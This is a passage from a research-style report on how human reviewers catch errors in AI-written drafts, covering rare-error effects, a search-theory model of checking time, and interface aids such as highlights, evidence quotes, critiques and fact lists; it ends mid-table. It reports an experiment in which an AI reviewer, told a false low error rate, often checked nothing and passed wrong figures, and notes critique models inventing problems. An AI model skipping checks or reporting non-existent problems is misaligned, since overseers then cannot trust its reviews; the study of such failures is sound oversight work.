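Hits may fall during a shift because reviewers tire, or because they start to require more evidence before flagging an error. Caruso and colleagues cite early studies of people watching or listening for occasional signals, in which the frequency of signals affected only the criterion. A reviewer who starts the day expecting errors and meets none may therefore demand more evidence by the afternoon, even if alert, and a break might not correct that. To separate the explanations, a team could randomly assign breaks, plant errors before and after them, and compare false alarms as well as hits.

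Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when a person's performance dips and they need a break. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 64 to 54 percent with reasonable reliability takes nearly 400 planted targets in each period. A large team could therefore use this method to compare schedules, but not to tell when one person needs a break.

### When errors are rare

When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent in 2005, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

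Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found signs that rarity causes misses in two ways. When targets were rarer, people required more evidence before reporting one and spent less time looking before deciding that nothing was there. Their sensitivity stayed the same, and so did the time they took to report targets they found. Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that rarity acts separately on the criterion and on the stopping rule. In the two-stage model, this means a low error rate lowers both D and S. Hout and colleagues' rapid-presentation experiment points to failures of perception as well.

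Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion was stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Shorter searches could also make the criterion look stricter, but they would lower the calculated sensitivity too, so they probably don't explain the whole shift.

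Factory inspectors behave similarly. In *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), they caught a smaller share of faults as the quality of incoming goods rose. The analysis suggested that they were trying to let through a constant number of faulty items per 100 inspected. For example, if 10 percent of items are faulty, inspectors who catch 80 percent of them let through two per 100. If 4 percent are faulty, they can catch half and still let through two.

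The rarity of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Similarly, a reviewer who often corrects wrong dates in AI reports could miss an invented quotation that appears in one report in a thousand.

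Errors that are easy to find can also shorten a search. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used an eye tracker to add a target to the display after people had started looking. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on target-free displays over three seconds (25 percent) sooner than in an experiment without the manipulation. They also looked at fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. Similarly, Ghylin and colleagues found that baggage screeners who took longer to find bombs also took longer to pass harmless bags.

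A team that plants only obvious errors may therefore teach its reviewers to stop searching early. The team would record a high hit rate on planted errors even though reviewers were searching less of every document.

### Countermeasures and their cost in false alarms

Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed to remove the effect of rare targets, including making people wait before answering, showing the display in two halves and recording people on video. A minimum time on the review screen may also fail, because a reviewer can wait without searching.

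Their own method, which added extra displays that always contained a target, worked better. In the eye-tracking experiment, hits on ordinary targets rose from 68 to 76 percent. Targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 percent of the total, so most of the gain came from fewer search failures. False alarms didn't change significantly. In an earlier experiment with a single target, people took 8 percent longer to pass displays without one. But the method didn't help people find a target that never appeared in the extra displays.

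*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image (double reading). Double reading may not reliably reduce the effect of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't, and they note that it may cost too much to use routinely.

Another approach removed the effect but caused an unacceptable number of false alarms. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people picked the item most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. They found rare targets as reliably as common ones, but they also picked something on every display that had no target. When other researchers had people then judge whether the chosen item was a target, the misses returned. Asking the reviewer of an AI report for "the most doubtful claim" would direct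 some checking, but the reviewer would still apply the same strict criterion when deciding whether to report it.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on its content. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments with feedback after every answer. When targets are rare, nearly all that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback that exaggerates misses has the opposite effect. In a mammography task, it made people so ready to report cancer that the usual pattern reversed, which means more false alarms. Exaggerating misses also requires misleading reviewers, which a team couldn't keep up for long.

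Accurate feedback helped in the 1973 factory study. The share of faults that inspectors missed fell by half after they began getting faster feedback on their performance, twelve weeks in. The study apparently had no control group, so other improvements could have contributed. The reported gain was in detectability, which suggests that the inspectors got better at telling faults from sound goods rather than just rejecting more. Prompt reports of real misses, with the evidence, are probably more useful to a reviewer than a message after every correct approval.

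Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a task in which rare targets were worth more, and people went for the most valuable ones however rare they were. That task contained many targets at a time, unlike a review in which most outputs have no error. Paying for reported errors would encourage false alarms unless the scheme took those into account.

### How much checking is worth the time

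A reviewer who checks less when errors are rare isn't necessarily careless. Lijo uses search theory to work out how long checking is worthwhile, measuring everything in minutes.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the draft contains an error | Varies |
| κ | Average time a search takes to find an error that is there, called τ earlier | 5 minutes |
| R | Time to repair an error found in review | 10 minutes |
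| c | Time an error costs if it gets through | 600 minutes |
| q† | Error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, κ/(c − R) | 0.85% |
| V* | Best checking time | Depends on q |

After V minutes of checking, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is about (q/κ) × exp(−V/κ). Finding one saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to the one minute that the checking takes:

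(q/κ) × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1

Solving this for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

The formula applies when q is above q†. Below that, the best time is zero.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

Above q†, the share of faulty drafts that get through stays the same. A more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until checking stops being worthwhile. The factory inspectors seemed to be doing something similar when they kept the outgoing share of faults constant, though the share they kept to may not have been the right one.

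This result depends on perfect judgement. If the reviewer recognizes only a share D of the errors they reach, the best time becomes κ ln(qD/q†), and the share of drafts that still contain an error becomes q† + q(1 − D). With a D of 0.80 and an error rate of 10 percent, the best time falls slightly to 11.2 minutes, and 2.8 percent of drafts still contain an error. The extra two percentage points are decision failures, which more searching can't remove. A more accurate AI would reduce them and so improve the finished work. Judgement therefore affects the best search time slightly, unlike in the task in *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*.

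Lijo's model also assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. The exact formula also requires an exponential search curve. With other curve shapes, checking time no longer rises with the logarithm of the error rate, but a reviewer who trusts the AI too much still never checks longer or lets fewer errors through than one whose trust is accurate.

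When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume that it is high, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent and the reviewer believes it is 1 percent. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and let through an error in 8.5 percent of drafts. This saves about 12 minutes of review per draft, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

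To justify not checking at all, someone must show that the error rate is below q†. Lijo calculates that in this example, showing this with 95 percent confidence would require auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors.

### The experiment on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, with at most one planted error among the nine figures. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the companies' filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

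The formula recommends checking gradually more as the error rate rises. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, the reviewer did check more at higher rates, but in 96 percent of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. It usually checked nothing at a rate of 2 percent and always checked everything at 10 percent and above. It rarely did a partial check, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors.

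In the comparison described earlier, Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent when it was actually 30 percent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, but it always checked something when it knew the true rate. It skipped an average of seven lookups per brief, which saved 21 minutes by the times given in its instructions. It passed wrong figures in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none, and these errors caused an average of 135 minutes of later work per brief.

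All the misses were search failures, since the reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5 percent of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. Omitting an unaudited reliability claim from an AI reviewer's instructions therefore looks safer than including it with a warning.

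The experiment covers only one AI model and one easy kind of check, and it tests no humans. People's instructions rarely state how serious a missed error would be, and people also get tired, form habits and develop their own view of a system from the drafts they see.

### After the first error

People who find one error often miss a second. A reviewer may feel that the job is done and stop, or keep looking only for similar errors. They may also have less attention for the search because they are still thinking about the first error.

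These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence supports different ones in different cases. As described earlier, missed second abnormalities were mostly decision failures in one chest X-ray study but mostly search failures in some abdominal X-rays. The aircraft inspector stopped searching after finding a broken frame.

Finding an error in an AI draft is often a reason to search longer. If the system misread one table, it may have taken other figures from the same table. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain an error, but once a reviewer finds one, there is a 30 percent chance that another remains. With Lijo's κ of 5 minutes and the same costs, the best length for a fresh search rises by κ ln 3, or about 5.5 minutes.

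Stopping after the first error is reasonable if the whole draft will be rewritten and someone will review the new version in full. If the author will correct only the errors the reviewer lists, any others will remain. The reviewer can note the first error and finish the planned search before working on the correction. This should reduce early stopping, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who reaches the second error and accepts it. To catch that kind of mistake, a colleague who hasn't seen the first error could judge the doubtful passages.

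### Large code changes and file order

The search curve may explain why a fixed review slot suits small code changes better than large ones. Suppose a random search takes 20 minutes on average to reach a fault in a 200-line change, and that this time is proportional to length. In a 30-minute slot, S is 0.78 for 200 lines, 0.53 for 400 and 0.31 for 800. Because the slot is fixed, the reviewer's speed in lines per hour doubles each time the length doubles.

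Splitting the 800 lines into four changes with 30 minutes each would restore S to 0.78, mostly because the reviewer would have two hours instead of half an hour. If the four reviews shared the original 30 minutes, S would still be 0.31. Splitting also makes it harder to find faults in how two parts of the code work together, because the parts may end up in different reviews. Reviewers may also check less of a large change themselves, like the programmer who relied on automated tests.

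File order matters most for a reviewer who works from top to bottom. If ten files take five minutes each and the reviewer stops after 30 minutes, S averages 0.60, but it is 1 for the first six files and 0 for the last four. If the tool always lists files alphabetically, the same files may go unread in every review. Shuffling the order would spread the misses across files without reducing their number, whereas putting the riskiest files first would reduce the harm from misses. Two reviewers who start at opposite ends would together cover all ten files in 30 minutes.

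This arithmetic treats each file as a separate place to search, but reviewers follow functions from one file to another and may skip a file because they have judged it harmless. To measure the effect of position, a team can plant the same fault in a file that appears first for half the reviewers and last for the other half. If reviewers find the fault less often in the last position but recognize it equally well in a cued test, the cause is a search failure rather than the difficulty of the fault.

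### Setting a review time from a measured search curve

To choose a review time, a team needs to know how many more errors reviewers catch with more time. It can measure this by randomly assigning time limits to similar outputs with planted errors, keeping the error rate realistic. Reviewers should know the limit before they start so that they can plan their search. The team shouldn't rely on comparing quick and slow reviewers in ordinary work, because the slow ones may be more careful or have harder documents.

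Suppose a team tests four limits and finds the hit rates below. One report in ten normally contains an error. As in Lijo's example, catching an error saves 590 minutes, so each extra percentage point on the hit rate saves an average of 0.59 minutes per report.

| Time limit | Hit rate | Extra minutes spent | Extra minutes saved per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.21 | 5 | 12.4 |
| 10 minutes | 0.44 | 5 | 13.6 |
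| 20 minutes | 0.67 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 40 minutes | 0.78 | 20 | 6.5 |

The move from 10 to 20 minutes pays for itself, but the move from 20 to 40 doesn't. To find a more exact time, the team can fit the search curve with a fixed non-search time, t₀:

hit rate = D × [1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/τ)]

These figures fit a D of 0.80, a τ of 10 minutes and a t₀ of 2 minutes. A cued test should give a similar D. If it gives a much higher one, reviewers may be leaving some errors unexamined even with 40 minutes, or the cue may have made them readier to report. The best time is then:

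t* = t₀ + τ ln[q × D × (c − R)/τ]

That is 2 + 10 × ln(4.72), or about 17.5 minutes. At that point reviewers would catch 63 percent of errors, miss 21 percent through search failures, and miss 16 percent through decision failures.

False alarms shorten the best time. If a reviewer who covered a whole report would raise two false alarms, and each takes five minutes to resolve, full coverage takes ten minutes longer and the best time falls to about 15 minutes. The team should also check whether F rises with longer limits, since See and colleagues associate too much time with false alarms.

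The estimate needs a lot of data. With 100 planted errors at each limit, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain between 10 and 20 minutes runs from about 10 to 36 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 6 to 21 minutes for ten more minutes of review. Fitting one curve to the results from all four limits uses the data better, but the estimate will still be approximate. The time lost to a missed error is often even less certain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with a low and a high value. If c is 300 minutes instead of 600, the best review time without false alarms falls from 17.5 to about 10.4 minutes.

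The result works best as an average for planning workloads. Twenty similar reports at 17.5 minutes each take just under six hours, and the reviewer can give harder reports more of that time and take breaks between reports. Longer reports need their own curve because τ grows with the amount to check. A new AI model also needs its own curve if its errors are harder to find. If only the error rate changes, the team can keep the curve and adjust the time. Halving the rate takes about seven minutes off each review.

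## Interface aids that direct attention or support judgement

Like extra time, the review screen can help reviewers catch more errors. It can mark a sentence as doubtful so that the reviewer looks there first. It can also help the reviewer judge a sentence they are already reading, by supplying a source passage, a calculation or a verdict. A mark on page nine would have brought Ines to the wrong percentage. Tom was already looking at that percentage and needed something to show him which number to divide by.

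Many aids affect both stages, and a gain at one can bring a loss at the other.

| Aid | Stage it targets | What happens when the aid is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on suspicious places in an image | Search | Readers often miss more of what it leaves unmarked | Several eye-tracking experiments with images |
| Computer rating shown only on request | Decision | A region nobody asks about gets no help | One comparison with 12 mammogram readers |
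| Highlights on doubtful passages | Search | Errors the AI repeats confidently stay unmarked | Mostly tests of the software, not of readers |
| Highlights linking an answer to given facts | Search for evidence | Readers accept wrong answers more readily | One 2025 experiment with AI answers |
| Quoted evidence without a verdict | Search for evidence | No measurable harm | One large 2025 experiment with AI sentences; the benefit later disappeared |
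| Evidence with reasoning and a verdict | Search for evidence and decision | Accuracy falls below the unaided level | The same experiment |
| Machine-written critiques | Both | Reviewers may report problems that don't exist | A 2024 study of critiques, and related work from 2025 and 2026 |
| Fact lists for omissions | Search | Facts missing from the list go unchecked | Tests on machine reviewers only |
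| AI recommendations | Decision | The reviewer's criterion shifts | One 2026 experiment with word puzzles |

### Computer marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a medical image that may show disease. The marks should prevent search failures, but they also affect how people search the rest of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe showed this in 2012 by tracking volunteers' eyes as they looked for targets in noisy images. When marks showed possible targets, the volunteers found more targets overall, but they looked at less of each image and missed unmarked targets more often than they did without marks.

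Radiologists also look at less of the image when they have AI support. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists. Each read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Unaided | With AI |
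|---|---|---|
| Cancers reported | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time to first look at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Neither the rise in hits nor the fall in false alarms was statistically significant on its own, but a measure that combines them across all possible criteria clearly improved. The hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 2.1 to 2.5, with little change in the criterion. The radiologists did not reach the cancers any sooner but looked at them for longer, so the benefit probably came mostly from better decisions.

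Those averages combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, separated them by choosing 60 cases in which the AI was often wrong. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening program read the cases unaided, then again with AI six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median hit rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI.

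False alarms also fell, from 79 to 61 percent, on 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked. The software marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion and showed the score with each mark, so a low score may have reassured readers about a spot they would otherwise have reported. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI.

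Fewer reports in both groups of cases suggest a stricter criterion. Shorter searches could also contribute, but the gaze results don't show whether they did. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, a small change that doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer. The AI missed 35 percent of the cancers in this test by design, so the overall harm in ordinary screening would be much smaller.

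Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, their gaze reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They reported 89 percent of these lesions with boxes and 72 percent without. But the gaze analysis included only images with a correct box, so it can't show whether people searched less when a lesion had no mark.

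The results for wrong boxes varied between readers. One radiologist found 8 of the 12 lesions that the boxes left unmarked when reading without boxes, but only 2 with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes. On normal images with a false box, the three together raised 13 false alarms in 36 readings, compared with 5 without boxes. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that a team average could hide one reviewer who relies almost entirely on the aid.

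Warning people that the software makes mistakes helps only partly. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a mild warning changed little. A strong warning not to use the software's marks reduced both misses and false alarms when a mark was wrong, but only false alarms when cancers were rarer. In every experiment, people still did worse when the marks were wrong.

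### Showing the computer's rating on request

Another design hides the computer's rating until the reader asks about a region. Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues describe such a system for mammograms in *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses*. They built it to help with decisions rather than to prevent oversights. Readers have to search the image themselves, with no marks to guide them or suggest that unmarked areas are clear.

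In 2013, Hupse and colleagues compared ratings on request with ordinary marks. Twelve readers each read 200 mammogram cases with both. The researchers scored how well readers located cancers while keeping false alarms below 20 percent. The average score was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with ratings on request, while ordinary marks made no difference. This result favors aids that support decisions, at least for readers who already search well. The ratings can't help a reader who never asks about the region with the cancer.

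*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out two weaknesses in this comparison. Cancers were much more common than in real screening, where people search differently. Readers also saw some mammograms more than once. The 2025 eye-tracking study's team is now testing whether AI information should appear immediately or on request, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*.

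The equivalent for an AI-written report would be a button beside each claim to show an automatic check of that claim. A reviewer like Tom, who reads everything but misjudges some of it, would probably gain more from the button than Ines would.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

For text and code, the closest equivalent to a CAD mark is a highlight on a passage that may be wrong. In an early experiment in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with different highlights. Highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to change led to faster work and more targeted edits, while highlighting the code that the AI model had been least likely to generate gave no benefit.

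Recent work has concentrated on finding the right passages to highlight. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested AI models on 10,066 passages that people had labeled as false or unsupported. One detector's highlights overlapped 74.9 percent of them. An AI model reviewed the missed passages and attributed 64 percent of them to mistakes in the human labels, so the real hit rate may be closer to 90 percent. The highlights were often too long or too short, and those that were too short left out an average of 31 words, which could include the error.

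Another method asks the AI the same question several times and highlights whatever changes between answers. *SpanUQ* (2026) checked uncertainty labels made this way against outside sources. Of 291 passages with high uncertainty, 22.3 percent were correct, so highlighting them would send reviewers to check true statements. Of the passages with low uncertainty, 8.6 percent were wrong because the model had repeated the same false claim in every answer. If all the unhighlighted passages in the sample of 2,000 were wrong at least that often, the highlights would cover at most about 60 percent of the errors.

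Neither result shows how well people review with the highlights. That depends partly on how much of the unmarked text they still check. Suppose the highlights cover a share p of the errors. Reviewers reach a share Sₘ of the marked errors and Sᵤ of the unmarked ones, and they would reach S₀ without any highlights. The highlights increase coverage only if:

p > (S₀ − Sᵤ)/(Sₘ − Sᵤ)

In the earlier worked example, S₀ was 0.65 and D was 0.80, which gave a hit rate of 52 percent. If reviewers reach 95 percent of marked errors but only 40 percent of unmarked ones, the highlights must cover more than 45 percent of errors to raise the hit rate. Covering 75 percent would raise it to 65 percent, while covering 40 percent would lower it slightly, to 50 percent. If reviewers stopped checking unmarked text, the highlights would have to cover 68 percent of errors to keep the hit rate at 52 percent.

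This calculation assumes D stays the same, but a highlight may also make reviewers more willing to report whatever it covers and to accept everything else. A team can test for this by planting errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted passages and comparing false alarms in each.

### Links to evidence and side-by-side sources

A highlight can also connect a claim to the evidence for it. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), AI models colored the key facts in a question and used the same colors where their answers relied on those facts. People then judged whether the answers were correct. With the colors, they took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62, and they accepted more of the correct answers but also more of the wrong ones.

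If a wrong answer counts as the error to detect, hits and false alarms both fell, as they would if readers had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting errors. The colors show that an answer used the facts in the question, but the reasoning can still be wrong. A reader who sees every number traced to its source may take that as proof of the conclusion. In Tom's case, the wrong percentage would have appeared beside two correctly linked revenue figures.

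In a sourced report, the link beside a claim might open a whole document or jump to the relevant passage, or the report might show the passage next to the claim. Each option leaves the reviewer less to search for than the one before. In the earlier example with two versions of the cued test, reviewers found the right source passage only 75 percent of the time. Showing it to them every time would raise the hit rate from 52 to 69 percent.

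If reviewers look no further than the displayed passage, the system's rate of showing the right passage replaces their own 75 percent rate of finding it. A system that shows the right passage 90 percent of the time would give a hit rate of 62 percent, and one that is right less than 75 percent of the time would do worse than no aid. A likely mistake is to show a sentence that supports the claim and leave out a later correction, so the interface should make it easy to open the full source at the displayed passage.

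Switching between two items in the same place on the screen can be a better way to compare them than viewing them side by side. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists compared current mammograms with earlier ones from the same women. Switching was about 15 percent faster, mainly because it took fewer eye movements, and accuracy was about 6 percent better.

Switching between two images works best when they are nearly identical, so it might suit two versions of a code file or a contract. An AI summary usually differs from its source in almost every line, so a reviewer would still need to find the matching passages. Side-by-side quotes seem more useful for that comparison.

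### Evidence with and without a verdict

Google DeepMind ran a large experiment on whether an aid should also interpret the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from AI answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, chosen quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to separate groups of about 72 people.

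The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Only about 60 percent of its verdicts on these were right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

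Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was no better than without assistance. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. A verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

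In the two-stage model, this experiment leaves out the choice of what to check, because the researchers had already selected each sentence. The quotations helped people find the evidence, and the verdict influenced their decision about it. Jain and colleagues report accuracy without separating false sentences people accepted from true ones they rejected, so the results don't show whether the verdicts changed people's sensitivity, their criterion or both.

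The experiment may also make quotations look safer than they are. The researchers divided the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, but the assistant could reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. In those cases, people who saw only the quotations may have had all the evidence they needed. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading.

The benefit also disappeared in a later round with the same pool of people. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer helped reliably, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than no aid. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent by then, so perhaps they had become good enough at finding evidence themselves. A team that adopts an evidence display should therefore retest it after its reviewers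 have had some practice.

### Machine-written critiques

A critique points to a passage and explains what may be wrong with it, so it affects both search and decision. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of AI-written code. As Jain and colleagues summarize the 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The study also reported that more comprehensive critiques contained more invented problems, which in this report's terms means that CriticGPT could get more hits only by raising more false alarms.

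A wrong critique wastes the reviewer's time, and persuasive wording could lead the reviewer to report a false problem in the final review. A missing critique may do more damage if the reviewer assumes the critic checked everything. Asking the critic to quote the faulty line and the requirement it breaks would give the reviewer the minimum evidence needed to judge the complaint.

One remedy for one-sided critiques is to show an argument for each side. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing people two complete traces from their assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. People no longer followed wrong verdicts, but they also gained nothing from the correct argument, so they may have ignored both.

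Comments beside a text can also distract from errors in it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studied AI responses that contained clarifying questions to the user, some of them next to a paragraph with a planted error. Participants who saw questions reported 23 percent of the errors next to a question and 37 percent of the others. A separate group that saw no questions reported 38 percent, so the harm seems limited to the paragraphs beside a question. Readers may have concentrated on answering the question, or assumed the AI had already thought carefully about that paragraph.

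Participants named the error in only 72 percent of the responses where they later said they had noticed it. The study doesn't show why they didn't report the rest, but a critique that drafts the correction could make reporting easier. Researchers would need to test its effect on response failures separately from its effect on detection.

### Fact lists for omissions

Highlights on a draft can't mark facts that are missing from it, so a fact list starts from the source. Without looking at the draft, a person or an AI model lists the facts that the source establishes. The reviewer then checks each fact and records whether the draft contains it. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

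The clinical-note study in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tested this on machine reviewers. It used 293 notes that each had one known fact removed, and 112 complete notes. In the most detailed method, one model extracted about 39 facts from the transcript. A second step removed unsupported or duplicate facts and graded the rest by clinical importance. The system then checked each fact separately and flagged the note if any critical fact was absent.

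| Machine reviewer | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, answered with a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Open question, answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Fact list, with each fact checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Fact list made and checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The d′ values, calculated from the two percentages, show that the open-question reviewers could barely tell faulty notes from complete ones. Changing the answer format mostly changed their criterion. Both fact-list methods were much more sensitive. The single-prompt method also had more room to reason than the open-question reviewers, which may explain part of its advantage.

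The list wasn't enough by itself. In a further test, a machine reviewer scored pairs of notes that were identical except that one was missing a fact. It scored the faulty note lower at a rate of 0.57 with an open question and 0.63 when it also had the list, compared with 0.50 by chance. A system that had to give a verdict on every fact reached 0.79. If people behave similarly, an interface should ask for an answer on each fact instead of showing the list in a sidebar.

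But the study didn't test whether people find more omissions with a fact list. A physician on the research team judged ten notes on which the fact-list system and an open-question reviewer disagreed, and agreed with the fact-list system every time, which supports the system's verdicts. The closest evidence on human reviewers comes from the study by Bedi and colleagues described earlier, in which clinicians found more omissions when software highlighted source sentences that the summary had probably left out.

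The lists also miss many errors. If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the flags from the most detailed method would be correct, but more than seven in ten notes with omissions would get no flag. Of the 57 omissions where the removed fact was restated elsewhere in the note, that method caught none and the single prompt caught four. A list of what the source contains also does little to expose invented content, since adding a falsehood doesn't remove any listed fact. Reviewers would still have to check the draft's claims against the source.

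Performance changed on notes from commercial products, where the detailed method flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4 percent of notes in which an earlier audit had verified no error. Some of the latter may have had omissions that the audit missed, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. When the method flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the right fact about three-quarters of the time. Naming the fact and giving the transcript passage behind it shows a reviewer where to look. The single-prompt method gives only a score, so the reviewer would have to search the whole note again.

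### Recommendations and hypotheses

An aid can change people's criterion without changing how many answers they get right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (March 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a hypothesis-driven design, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but gave no recommendation.

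Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who had no AI. Their criterion was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion still shifted.

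A hit in this experiment meant recognizing a theme, not finding an error, so the direction of the shift doesn't apply directly to error review. If an AI recommends approving a document, people may need less evidence to accept it and so more evidence to report an error. For a reviewer who recognizes 80 percent of the errors they examine and wrongly reports 10 percent of correct items, a shift of 0.34 in that direction would reduce these rates to 69 and 5 percent. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the size of the shift in professional review is unknown.

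People took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven design, which avoids giving a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. At those speeds, a reviewer with ten minutes could judge about 12 claims instead of 21, leaving nine unreviewed even if their criterion stayed the same.

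## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The reviewers in the earlier worked example reach 65 percent of errors (S) and recognize 80 percent of those (D), so they report 52 percent of all errors. Raising S by 15 points would lift this hit rate to 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80), while raising D by the same amount would lift it to about 62 percent (0.65 × 0.95).

Raising D from 0.80 to 0.95 is harder than raising S from 0.65 to 0.80, though both are increases of 0.15, because it means correcting three out of four misjudgements rather than preventing fewer than half of the search failures. Practice in the baggage experiment corrected only about half of the misjudgements, which here would raise the hit rate to about 59 percent. Halving the search failures instead would raise it to 66 percent.

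### Adding costs and false alarms

Suppose one report in ten contains an error, catching it saves 590 minutes, and each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve. A random search takes ten minutes on average to reach an error, so an S of 0.65 requires about 10.5 minutes of searching. Each report also has ten correct claims, and reviewers wrongly flag a fifth of those they reach (F = 0.20). The table compares four remedies, in minutes per report.

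| Change | Hit rate | Saved by catching errors | Extra work | Extra false alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
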